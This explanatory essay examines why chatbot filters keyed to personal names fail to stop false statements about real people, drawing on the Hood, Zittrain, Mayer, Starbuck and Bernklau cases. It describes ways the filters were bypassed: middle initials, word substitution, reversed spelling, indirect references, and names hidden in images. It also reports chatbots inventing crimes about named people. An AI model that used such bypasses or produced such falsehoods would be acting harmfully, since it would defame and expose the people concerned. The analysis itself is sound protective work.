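# Why output filters keyed to names cannot protect individuals from model-generated falsehoods

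## False statements about real people, and what protecting a person would require

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot sometimes make false and damaging statements about real people, such as crimes they never committed, jobs they never held or marriages that never took place. Some of those people have complained to the companies or to regulators. One common response is a name filter, software outside the model that stops or alters an answer when a listed personal name appears in it. But readers can also recognize a person from an office they hold, a family tie, a birthdate or a pronoun such as "she". These indirect references, which omit the full name, may give the filter nothing to match.

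In an invented example, Clara Venn, the treasurer of a small town called Eastmere, discovers that a contractor is bribing town officials and reports it. A resident later asks a chatbot about the affair and reads that Venn took the bribes. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) collects real cases of this kind. In one, a chatbot described Brian Hood as a convicted criminal, when he had blown the whistle on a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank.

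### What a model stores, and where the filter sits

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. The chatbot picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous collection of text through the program, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In the second stage, post-training, developers use human ratings and automatic scoring to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

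Whatever the model retains about Clara Venn is spread across those weights. Hamburg's data protection authority based a legal argument on this in 2024. It holds that training turns facts about people into abstract mathematical representations, so the model contains no personal data. The law professor Théodore Christakis explained this position in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Many lawyers disagree, and Christakis sums up their reply as "If it comes out, it must be in there." Whoever is right about the law, the model has no entry for Clara that an engineer could look up and correct.

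A chatbot, however, also includes ordinary software around the model. Christakis lists some of what companies add: programs that detect references to people, a check for whether someone has asked for removal, and output filters. An output filter reads the model's text before it reaches the user and intervenes when a rule matches. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still generate the same falsehood, and any product that runs the model without the filter will pass it on.

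### Why models invent facts about people

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, none correct. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

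It is natural to blame bad sources, and bad sources do contribute. But Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument turns writing into a sorting task. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Now set a quiz in which half the items come from true training text and half are errors picked at random, and use the model to mark it: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then obeys

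err ≥ 2 × err(quiz) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err(quiz) is the share of quiz items that the model sorts wrongly. The term δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above that threshold and how often they appear in real text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones in the quiz must also produce false ones when it writes.

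To estimate how often this will happen, the paper builds on Alan Turing's finding that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. For facts with no pattern behind them, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate at a rate roughly no lower than the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears all over the training text. *PhantomBench*, a 2026 test built on nonexistent concepts, also treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. A model is therefore more likely to fabricate something about a town treasurer mentioned in two newspaper articles than about Einstein.

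The theorem explains well why a model would make up Clara's birthday, degree or previous employer, where there are many wrong answers and no pattern to learn. It fits yes-or-no questions such as "Did the treasurer take bribes?" less well. With only two possible answers, the ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is no longer small, so the inequality above guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues need a separate, weaker result for these questions.

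Post-training should teach a model to answer "I don't know", and to some extent it does, but most tests of language models reward guessing. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. In an example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in a factual test and got more than three quarters wrong, yet had a slightly higher accuracy score than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more and made many fewer errors.

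They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Errors fell on every model, but so did accuracy, which gives a developer competing on accuracy a reason to leave the remedy out. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Magnussen and Böhme would apply this to people in particular, by penalizing wrong answers about a person more heavily in post-training or by training models to decline questions about people who are not famous. Either change would help Clara if developers made it, but the chatbot would also withhold correct information about her.

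Some of the worst falsehoods contain a good deal of truth, so missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent years reporting on trials. In August 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser and a con man who preyed on widows. Magnussen and Böhme point out that the crimes were real and that he had covered them. Clyde Vanel, a New York legislator, had called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment, and a model wrongly identified Vanel as the accused. Mark Walters had received an award from a gun-rights foundation, and a model falsely described him as its treasurer. In each case, the name and the offense or organization appear together in the source text, but the model gets the connection between them wrong. Clara Venn is vulnerable to this error because nearly everything in print about her also contains the word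 "bribery".

Models also merge people who share a name. One output combined Felix Grundy, who left the US Senate in 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who joined it in 1929, into a single senator who served two terms. Fame does not explain much about which person a model favors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) scored scientists' fame by page length, page views and external links, then examined questions where a model had to choose between two scientists and its answers to two check questions did not settle the choice. In several settings, the model chose the more famous scientist less than half the time. Magnussen and Böhme concede that nobody fully understands what causes errors about people, and that few cases have been documented.

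### How often models get people wrong

The large developers publish error rates with their new models, but these rates combine all subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counts how many new answers contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of repeated errors would be close to what someone in Clara's position would want if OpenAI reported it separately for statements about people.

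A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer factual errors for the new version of Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. The comparison used three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations with flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. A second model with web access graded the responses. OpenAI warns in both documents that such rates do not reflect everyday use, because it chose the prompts to provoke mistakes.

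The share of answers containing an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are wrong. For the older GPT-5.2, AIgazine reported that 0.8% of claims were wrong, while 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. Longer answers about a person widen this gap. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, a biography of thirty claims will contain at least one falsehood about a quarter of the time.

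Other rates measure what a model does when it lacks the answer, and a model with better recall can still produce more falsehoods. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, an independent test of general knowledge, but 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, so it gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

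FActScore comes closer to measuring false statements about real people, because it asks for short biographies and checks them fact by fact. OpenAI's 2025 results for GPT-5 show average FActScore error rates from 1.0% to 5.7% across five models with web browsing on. These conditions make low error rates easier to achieve. The FActScore prompt printed in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) supplies the name of "a well-known entity" such as a scientist, an artist or a music group, a category that does not include town treasurers.

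Testing models on obscure people is hard because somebody has to know the right answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by asking 29 models about his own life and marking the replies himself. He then tested whether other models could do the marking. The best of them detected the known errors with an F1 score of 0.93 (the measure combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). One computer scientist is a very small sample, and an academic with a public record is easier to get right than most people. None of these tests gives a rate for private individuals, so the frequency of cases like Clara's is unknown.

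### Six ways to mean Clara Venn

If a model contains a falsehood about a person and will output it in some form, that form determines whether a filter can catch it and who will understand it.

| Kind of reference | Example | Who can tell who is meant |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | "Clara Venn took the bribes." | Anyone who knows of her, unless they think of a namesake |
| Part of the name | "Venn took the bribes." | Anyone who knows the story concerns Eastmere |
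| Office | "The treasurer of Eastmere took the bribes." | Anyone who opens the town's website |
| Family tie | "Owen Hale's wife took the bribes." | People who know the couple |
| Bundle of facts | "The bribes went to a woman born on March 4, 1971, who works at Eastmere town hall." | Colleagues, relatives, anyone with a list of birthdates |
| Pronoun | "She took the bribes." | Whoever read the sentence before it |

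Namesakes, such as another Clara Venn who teaches piano in a different town, also have a stake in this. The facts in a bundle are quasi-identifiers, meaning they can identify someone only in combination.

Pronouns are the hardest case for a name filter, because the name may appear only in the user's question. If a resident asks whether Clara Venn took bribes and the model replies, "Yes, she pleaded guilty," the reply contains no name to match, but the resident still knows who "she" is.

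### What counts as protection

A measure protects a person if it meets three conditions:

1. The falsehood does not reach readers who can tell who is meant.
2. True statements about the person, and statements about namesakes, are left alone.
3. The protection holds across products, later models and newly invented falsehoods.

The condition about readers follows defamation law. According to a Jotwell review of Eugene Volokh's article *Large Libel Models?*, a publisher in that law is roughly anyone who communicates a defamatory statement about a person to at least one other person. For Clara, the reader who matters might be a colleague who can recognize her without a name. The review also gives a reason to prefer prevention to compensation. A private person who hears from a friend that a certain question produces a falsehood about them usually doesn't know who else has seen it, and will struggle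 to prove damage.

Leaving true statements alone matters because suppressing them also harms people. Clara reported the bribery, which is probably the best thing anyone could learn about her, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss her hides it. Magnussen and Böhme make the same complaint about Bernklau, whose readers and possible employers may not find his work if a chatbot cannot print his name.

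A company handling a single complaint can easily overlook whether its fix will last. Three attempts to get Kalai's birthday produced three different dates, and each chatbot gave his dissertation a different title. Suppressing the claim that Clara took bribes does not prevent the model from generating a claim next month that she resigned in disgrace, and it does not affect another company's product built on the same model.

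These conditions are in tension, and a measure can meet each of them to varying degrees. A chatbot that declined every question related to Eastmere would keep the accusation from Clara's neighbors, but it would also never tell them who reported the bribes.

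## How a filter on names works and what it blocks by mistake

A name filter needs only a list of names and a rule for comparing text with it. OpenAI has not published the filter it added to ChatGPT, but users' reports from 2023 onward are detailed enough to roughly reconstruct it. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) sums up the behavior as a single rule that deletes the answer and prints an error message if the name comes up.

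### From the model's text to the error message

Because the model writes in words and fragments of words, "Clara Venn" might arrive as "Clara", " V" and "enn". No single piece matches the listed name, so the software has to store the answer so far and recheck all of it whenever a new piece arrives.

It also has to normalize the text, which means putting it into one standard form so that differences in typing don't matter. A simple version changes capitals to small letters, removes accents, replaces punctuation with spaces and reduces runs of spaces to one. After that, "CLARA VENN" and "Clara Venn's" both contain "clara venn". In pseudocode:

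```
blocked = ["clara venn"]
answer = ""

for each piece the model produces:
    answer = answer + piece
    text = normalize(answer)
    for each name in blocked:
        if name occurs in text as whole words:
            erase the answer from the screen
            show "I'm unable to produce a response."
            stop
    show piece
```

Suppose a resident asks, "Did Clara Venn take bribes?" Here are four answers the model might give:

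| Answer | Text the software compares with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clara Venn took the bribes." | clara venn took the bribes | The filter halts the answer |
| "The treasurer of Eastmere took the bribes." | the treasurer of eastmere took the bribes | The resident reads it |
| "Owen Hale's wife took the bribes." | owen hale s wife took the bribes | The resident reads it |
| "Yes, she pleaded guilty." | yes she pleaded guilty | The resident reads it |

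All four accuse the same woman, but the filter stops only one of them. It would also stop "Clara Venn reported the bribes" at the same point, because it matches the name before the model has produced the rest of the sentence.

A developer could run the same check on the question. That would stop the answer that used "she", since the resident typed the full name, but it wouldn't catch a question about "the treasurer".

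A filter for "Clara Venn" misses "Clara J. Venn" because the initial separates the two listed words. The developer can allow for a letter in between, or add "C. Venn" and "Venn, Clara" to the list, but looser rules also block answers about more people who are not Clara. Checking the output piece by piece can also block the wrong person. If the model is writing about a Clara Venner and the surname arrives as " Venn" and "er", the software finds a complete match after " Venn" and halts the answer. Waiting for the next piece before deciding would fix that.

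ChatGPT's filter behaved much like this. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whose own name was on the list, described it in an Atlantic article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). The chatbot could write about him if it included his middle initial, or if the user told it to write "banana" instead of his name. A model that had learned to avoid the subject of Zittrain would probably have refused in those cases too, so the block seems to have been separate software applied at the last step. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered the error. The question did not contain the name in its normal spelling, so the filter must have matched text that the model produced.

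The timing was less consistent than in the pseudocode. Some answers stopped just before Zittrain's name and others a couple of syllables into it. One theory is that ChatGPT shows text while the check is still running, since holding back every answer until the check is complete would slow the service for everyone. That would also explain why users saw unfinished answers disappear.

### Brian Hood's complaint

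Brian Hood's name was probably the first on the list. Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public then told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal he had exposed. On March 21, 2023, his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that comes before a defamation suit in Australia. According to Crikey, they alleged that ChatGPT had told users a court found Hood guilty over bribes to officials in Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Nepal.

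Hood later told The Courier, a newspaper in his region, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. Some were entirely correct about names, dates and places, and then came the claim that he had spent 30 months in jail. A reader who checked a few of the details would have found them accurate.

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI resolved it in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements within Hood's 28-day deadline. The programmer Simon Willison's 2024 post about that article, which has the same title, describes an out-of-court settlement. Hood mentions neither an agreement nor a settlement. He told The Courier that OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter at first and then pointed to a small disclaimer on its website. After he took the story to the press, the company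 corrected what the newer version of ChatGPT said about his role and made the older version return an error when someone asked about him. He dropped the case because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the changes had reduced the damages he could expect to win. His version deserves the most weight because he was a party to the dispute.

Wilding also notes in *Test case tanks* that the newer model no longer repeated the accusation. He adds that Hood would have had to prove that the falsehood reached anyone beyond the first user, or at least an audience large enough to justify substantial damages.

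The filter remained in place after the dispute ended, and reporters who asked ChatGPT about Hood in December 2024 still got the error message. If the newer model's account of him was still correct by then, the filter was blocking accurate information about a man who reported a crime.

### The other names

Few people noticed this until late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT could not print "David Mayer". They tried other names, and by early December they had a list of six: Mayer, Hood, Zittrain, Jonathan Turley, Guido Scorza and David Faber.

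Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had the clearest grievance after Hood. In April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, at a faculty where he had never taught, and had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. In an email quoted in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), he said it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

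Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicly explained how people could use the European Union's privacy law to have ChatGPT's data about them deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI handled his request by adding his name to the list. The reason for blocking Faber, a CNBC news anchor, remains unknown.

Zittrain had never complained about anything ChatGPT wrote about him. When he asked OpenAI why it had blocked his name, he learned that the company had spot-checked a few professors around 2023, and whatever the checker saw about him was bad enough to put him on the list. OpenAI also told him it blocked only a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept generating false claims about the person.

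Suing OpenAI did not guarantee that the filter would block a person's name. Radio host Mark Walters sued the company in 2023 after a model generated a false claim that he was the treasurer of a gun-rights foundation, but ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried his name.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block by December 3. It did not explain which David Mayer, if any, the flag referred to. Many users decided it meant David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum. But ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and he said he had never asked for removal.

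Another candidate was David Mayer, a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used the same name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that he spent his last years with blocked travel plans, frozen payments and interrupted correspondence. OpenAI would not comment on whether his case was related to the error. Even if it wasn't, his trouble came from the same flaw, because the system compared names and could not distinguish between people who shared one.

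### Where the filter did not apply

The blocks affected only the ChatGPT apps and website. Ars Technica found that the listed names caused no errors in OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, or in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers.

A block in ChatGPT would therefore not stop a local news site's question-and-answer tool, built on the same model, from generating an accusation against Clara, unless the site kept its own list. OpenAI could also apply the filter to the API, but that would cut off text in thousands of products whose makers might not know why.

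It is unclear whether any of the old blocks remain in 2026. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, confirmed on December 4, 2024, that the five names other than Mayer's still produced the error, and nobody seems to have published a test since. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page current in 2026, people covered by some privacy laws can ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in answers, for example because it is inaccurate or excessive. A company can honor such a request without a name filter, for instance by training the model to refuse questions about the person, so the fact that OpenAI accepts requests doesn't show that the old blocks remain.

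### Namesakes, class lists and web pages

The people a name filter harms by mistake usually have no connection with the original complaint. Futurism reports that one user changed their name in ChatGPT's settings to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it. A real David Mayer would have had the same problem with any letter or résumé that contained his name. According to Entrepreneur, users could not type another question after the error. They could only ask for the same answer again, which produced the same error.

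Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil named David Mayer. The filter cannot leave out one line, so the teacher loses the whole list. Likewise, the Clara Venn who teaches piano could not get the chatbot to write a concert program with her name on it, and neither could the venue, the other performers or the local paper.

A listed name can also stop the chatbot from processing a text or image that contains it. Because its article on the blocks contained the names, Ars Technica expected that ChatGPT would be unable to answer questions about it. A website's owner could deliberately add a listed name to a page to keep the chatbot from processing it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of a math equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user would see an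 ordinary equation and not know why ChatGPT had stopped.

An output filter is triggered only if the answer repeats the name, so a trick like this may not work every time. But the pages most likely to contain Clara's name are the ones that report what she did. If a resident gave the chatbot the newspaper's account of the bribery and asked for a summary, they would probably get an error, even if the account was accurate.

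Zittrain himself asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, the internet research center at Harvard that he helped start. It named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it began to answer again and then stopped with the error. A filter would produce the second response. The first is harder to explain, because the filter as users described it halts an answer and does not edit it. The model may have omitted him as it might omit anyone, or OpenAI may have had another control in place. Either way, a reader of the first answer would have had no sign that a name was missing, whereas an error message at least shows that something went wrong.

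### How many of the blocks concern the right person

A short calculation gives the rate of mistakes about namesakes. Suppose a name appears *N* times in a chatbot's answers over some period, and *k* of those mentions refer to the protected person. A filter that blocks every mention makes *N* blocks, of which *k* concern her. The share of its blocks that hit the right person, a measure called precision, is therefore

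precision = *k* / *N*

The fraction *k*/*N* is Clara's share of all the mentions of the name. Better matching doesn't improve it. If the software misses some mentions because of odd spellings, and catches a fraction *r* of everyone's, it makes *rN* blocks, *rk* of them about her, so her share is still *k*/*N*. To do better, a filter has to treat mentions of Clara differently from mentions of her namesakes, and the name alone doesn't distinguish them. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor who spoke to The Wall Street Journal about the Mayer case, described the task as finding ways to make shared names unique.

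The figures in this example are invented. In one month, 1,000 answers contain the name "Clara Venn" once each. Of these, 150 are about the treasurer, and 30 of those repeat the bribery accusation. The other 850 are about the piano teacher and other namesakes.

| | Answers | Share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks | 1,000 | 100% |
| About the treasurer | 150 | 15% |
| About the treasurer and accusing her of taking bribes | 30 | 3% |

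For each accusation it blocks, the filter also blocks about 32 other answers. If there were no other Clara Venns, it would block only the 150 answers about the treasurer. Its precision would rise to 100%, but four out of five of the blocked answers would still not accuse her.

The share of a name filter's blocks that apply to the intended person depends on how often the chatbot mentions each person with that name. Ars Technica guesses that "hundreds if not thousands" of people are called David Mayer. If there were 1,000 and the chatbot mentioned them all equally often, a block meant for one would be right 0.1% of the time. In practice, mentions are very unequal, so counting the people with a name isn't enough. If only two people have a name, one a film star and the other a private person, the private person might account for almost none of the mentions, and nearly every block would remove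 a mention of the star.

The ChatGPT list therefore understates how often a name filter would block the wrong person if it were used more widely. Apart from Mayer, the people on the list were public figures, and a name like Jonathan Zittrain is rare. Most mentions of such a name probably refer to the person OpenAI meant, so the filter would rarely block mentions of a namesake. A list open to everyone with a complaint would include many more private people with common names, for whom *k*/*N* is low.

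### What the filter does well

A name filter is still more reliable at blocking a particular name than attempts to control what the model generates. Slight changes to a question, or to the conversation before it, can lead a language model to a very different answer, and nobody can reliably predict which changes will do this. Zittrain, in the article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center volume, concludes that a coarse filter is the only way to be sure of removing a particular word. If "clara venn" is on the list and the software checks the text before showing it, the reader will not see those two words in that order, however the model arrived at them.

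Checking text against a short list of names also takes negligible computing compared with running the model. An engineer can add a name the day a complaint arrives, without retraining anything, and can remove one just as easily, as OpenAI did with David Mayer. Anyone can test whether the block works by typing the name.

A name filter blocks even falsehoods that nobody has seen yet, provided the answer contains the name. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed blocking known false claims instead, which would let true statements through, but someone has to discover each falsehood first.

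The best argument for the filter, however, is that an employer, a landlord or a new acquaintance usually starts with little more than a name and asks "Who is Clara Venn?" The answer will almost certainly repeat the name in its first sentence, so the filter stops it before any accusation appears. The falsehood could also mislead these readers most easily, because they know nothing about her that would make them doubt it, while a neighbor who asks about "the treasurer" may remember that she was the one who went to the police.

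How much a name filter protects someone depends on the share of damaging answers that contain the person's full name, which nobody seems to have measured. If it were 80%, a filter would block four out of five accusations against Clara in the product that used it. That would be a large benefit for very little work, and for someone with a rare name and an urgent problem, it could well be worth the loss of some true answers. The remaining fifth would refer to her by her office, a family tie or a pronoun, and would mainly reach people who already know her or have just asked about her.

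The low cost also tempts companies to stop at a name filter. Techdirt calls hard-coded names possibly the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and doubts that the approach can scale. In December 2024, OpenAI told Zittrain that a more refined tool was still on its to-do list. By then, the patch from early 2023 had been running largely unmodified for more than a year and a half.

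## What happened after companies blocked people's names

Besides OpenAI, at least two companies appear to have blocked a person's name after that person complained: Meta with the activist Robby Starbuck, and Microsoft with the journalist Martin Bernklau. In a separate dispute over a birthdate, OpenAI argued against using a block. Much of the evidence comes from the people who complained, and nobody ran a controlled test, but it is fairly clear what each measure missed.

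### Starbuck and Meta

Starbuck campaigns against diversity programs at American companies. On August 5, 2024, a motorcycle dealership that he had angered posted a screenshot of output from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, that put him at the US Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. When he asked the chatbot about himself, its answer also included the claim that police had arrested him over the riot. According to the complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he was at home in Tennessee on the day of the riot, and nobody has ever charged him with a crime.

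Starbuck's lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. Facebook support replied that Starbuck might want to contact whoever had posted the content, although Meta's chatbot had generated it. On August 23, Meta's lawyer said that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about Starbuck and considered the matter closed. But Starbuck alleges that in early December the chatbot gave one of his relatives an answer that cited photos and videos of him at the riot, and that a colleague received an answer saying Starbuck faced a misdemeanor charge.

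Meta had apparently turned to a cruder measure by April 11, 2025, when the Meta AI website answered questions about Starbuck with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." He alleges that Meta AI still repeated the falsehood when a user did not type his full name. That month he asked it who "the guy" was who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and when he asked another question, it repeated that he had been involved in the riot.

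Both of those answers contained his name, so a filter that checked the output would have stopped them. Meta may have checked only the user's question, or the exchange may have taken place before the block, since the complaint gives no exact date for the exchange or the block. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) also reports Starbuck's statement that Meta AI still included his name in news stories, and that users could then ask for more information about him. A block that checks only questions would miss these follow-up questions too, because a user who has just read a story about Starbuck can ask what else "he" has done.

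The other gap was in the voice feature Meta had launched for its messaging apps in September 2024. The complaint alleges that on about April 21, 2025, a colleague asked it about Starbuck and was told that he had promoted Holocaust denial and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the riot. Both claims were new. Starbuck then questioned the feature himself and recorded it. When he asked whether he was fit to be around children, given what it had already generated about him, the response recommended that the authorities consider taking away his parental rights. An ordinary user would be less likely to hear that, so the answers to his colleague are better evidence of what the feature would produce for someone who simply wanted to know about him.

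Meta could have closed this gap with a name filter. If a model generates text that other software reads aloud, a developer can check the text first. The statements Starbuck sued over all named him, so a filter applied to every Meta product would probably have caught them. His case is good evidence that companies apply blocks unevenly, but weaker evidence about how filters handle answers that leave the name out.

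No court ruled on these allegations, but Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized to Starbuck on X for the results and for the fact "that the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem." The two sides settled in August 2025 without disclosing the financial terms, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

If the allegations are right, the block failed every part of the test for protection. The accusation still reached people who knew Starbuck, it spread to another product through the voice feature with new falsehoods added, and the website withheld true statements about him. The loss of true statements mattered particularly to Starbuck. According to the complaint, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok were by then answering that no credible evidence placed him at the Capitol and that the claim came from Meta AI's error. Users who asked Meta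 AI got no such correction. He argued that the refusals made things worse because people would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

Meta's lawyer had also claimed in August 2024 that other companies' chatbots were producing similar answers. Starbuck says he knows of none that did so before Meta AI. If the lawyer was right, blocking Starbuck's name at Meta could not have stopped those answers.

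### Bernklau and Microsoft

Bernklau, the German court reporter whom Copilot described as a child abuser, found out by accident when he asked Bing's version of Copilot about himself to see how his stories were doing online. According to Futurism, the chatbot also gave his full address, his phone number and a route planner to his home. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint, reasoning that no real person was the author of the statements.

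heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the accusations against Bernklau disappeared after a data protection official in Bavaria contacted Microsoft, but that the chatbot then generated them again. Bernklau told The Register that Microsoft had promised to delete the false content, but that the deletion "only lasted three days". His name then seemed to be completely blocked. He added that the results had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months, so the block may not have been stable either.

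It is unclear what Microsoft deleted, since Copilot could accuse Bernklau even if no web page had. It could make the same mistake again as long as it could still link his name to the crimes he had reported on. Lawyers, judges and others whose work involves defendants run the same risk, according to heise online.

The deletion did not last. The apparent block on Bernklau's name that replaced it also failed, because it hid a career's worth of his reporting along with the accusations. A block on his name would at least keep his address and phone number out of the answer, whereas software that suppressed only the claim that he was a criminal would have left them in.

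Nobody seems to have published a test that asked Copilot about "the retired court reporter from Tübingen", so it is unclear from this case whether the block also worked when a question described Bernklau without naming him. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, a video for the German broadcaster DW, that his attempt at legal action initially failed. No later ruling or settlement seems to be public.

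### The birthdate that OpenAI would not correct

OpenAI itself argued against blocking a name in a dispute over a much smaller error. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthdate for a public figure. On April 29, 2024, the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on the person's behalf with the Austrian data protection authority, without naming him. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

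Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) reports that OpenAI refused because correction was not possible. The company could block data for prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything about him. According to noyb's account, as quoted by Christakis for the IAPP, OpenAI added that this would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed, since Schrems was a public figure.

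This is a sound objection to a name filter, but OpenAI was already using one on Brian Hood, who was a mayor when he complained. The seriousness of the falsehood may explain the difference. A false report of a prison sentence can end a political career, while a wrong guess at a celebrity's birthdate, Christakis's example when he warns against fines for harmless errors, rarely does any damage.

OpenAI's decision not to block Schrems's name gave him no protection, because ChatGPT could still give the wrong birth date. A block would have withheld the date from people who asked about him by name, but it would also have withheld every true statement about his work. It might still have missed the question "When was the founder of noyb born?", because ChatGPT could answer with a date and call him "he" instead of using his name.

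The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian authority first tried to get the parties to agree. In September 2024 it concluded that the case was not for Austria alone, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit on January 20, 2025. It was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it, and no decision seems to have appeared since. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the Irish authority is also handling noyb's complaint about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of two of his children.

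Both complaints rest on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a person is named. The glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines the people the GDPR protects as those who can be identified "directly or indirectly". A person can be identified by name, but also by details such as an identification number or facts about their social identity. "The treasurer of Eastmere took the bribes" therefore concerns an identifiable person just as much as the sentence with Clara's name does.

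Jansen asks whether an invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data at all, and concludes that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. An accusation in reply to a resident's question about the town's finances would appear factual. If the Irish authority takes the same view, a company that suppresses only the sentence containing the name will have solved only part of its legal problem.

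### When regulators accept a filter

The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts output filters on strict terms. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) ranks retraining first, because retraining on corrected data can erase or correct what the model has learned. But retraining a large model can cost more than a single request justifies. A company may then filter the system's outputs, if it can show that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL takes to mean that people cannot circumvent it.

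ChatGPT's filter would not have met that standard, because a middle initial was enough to get around it. Taken literally, the standard may be too high for any filter that only matches names, since a user can always ask for an answer that leaves out the names.

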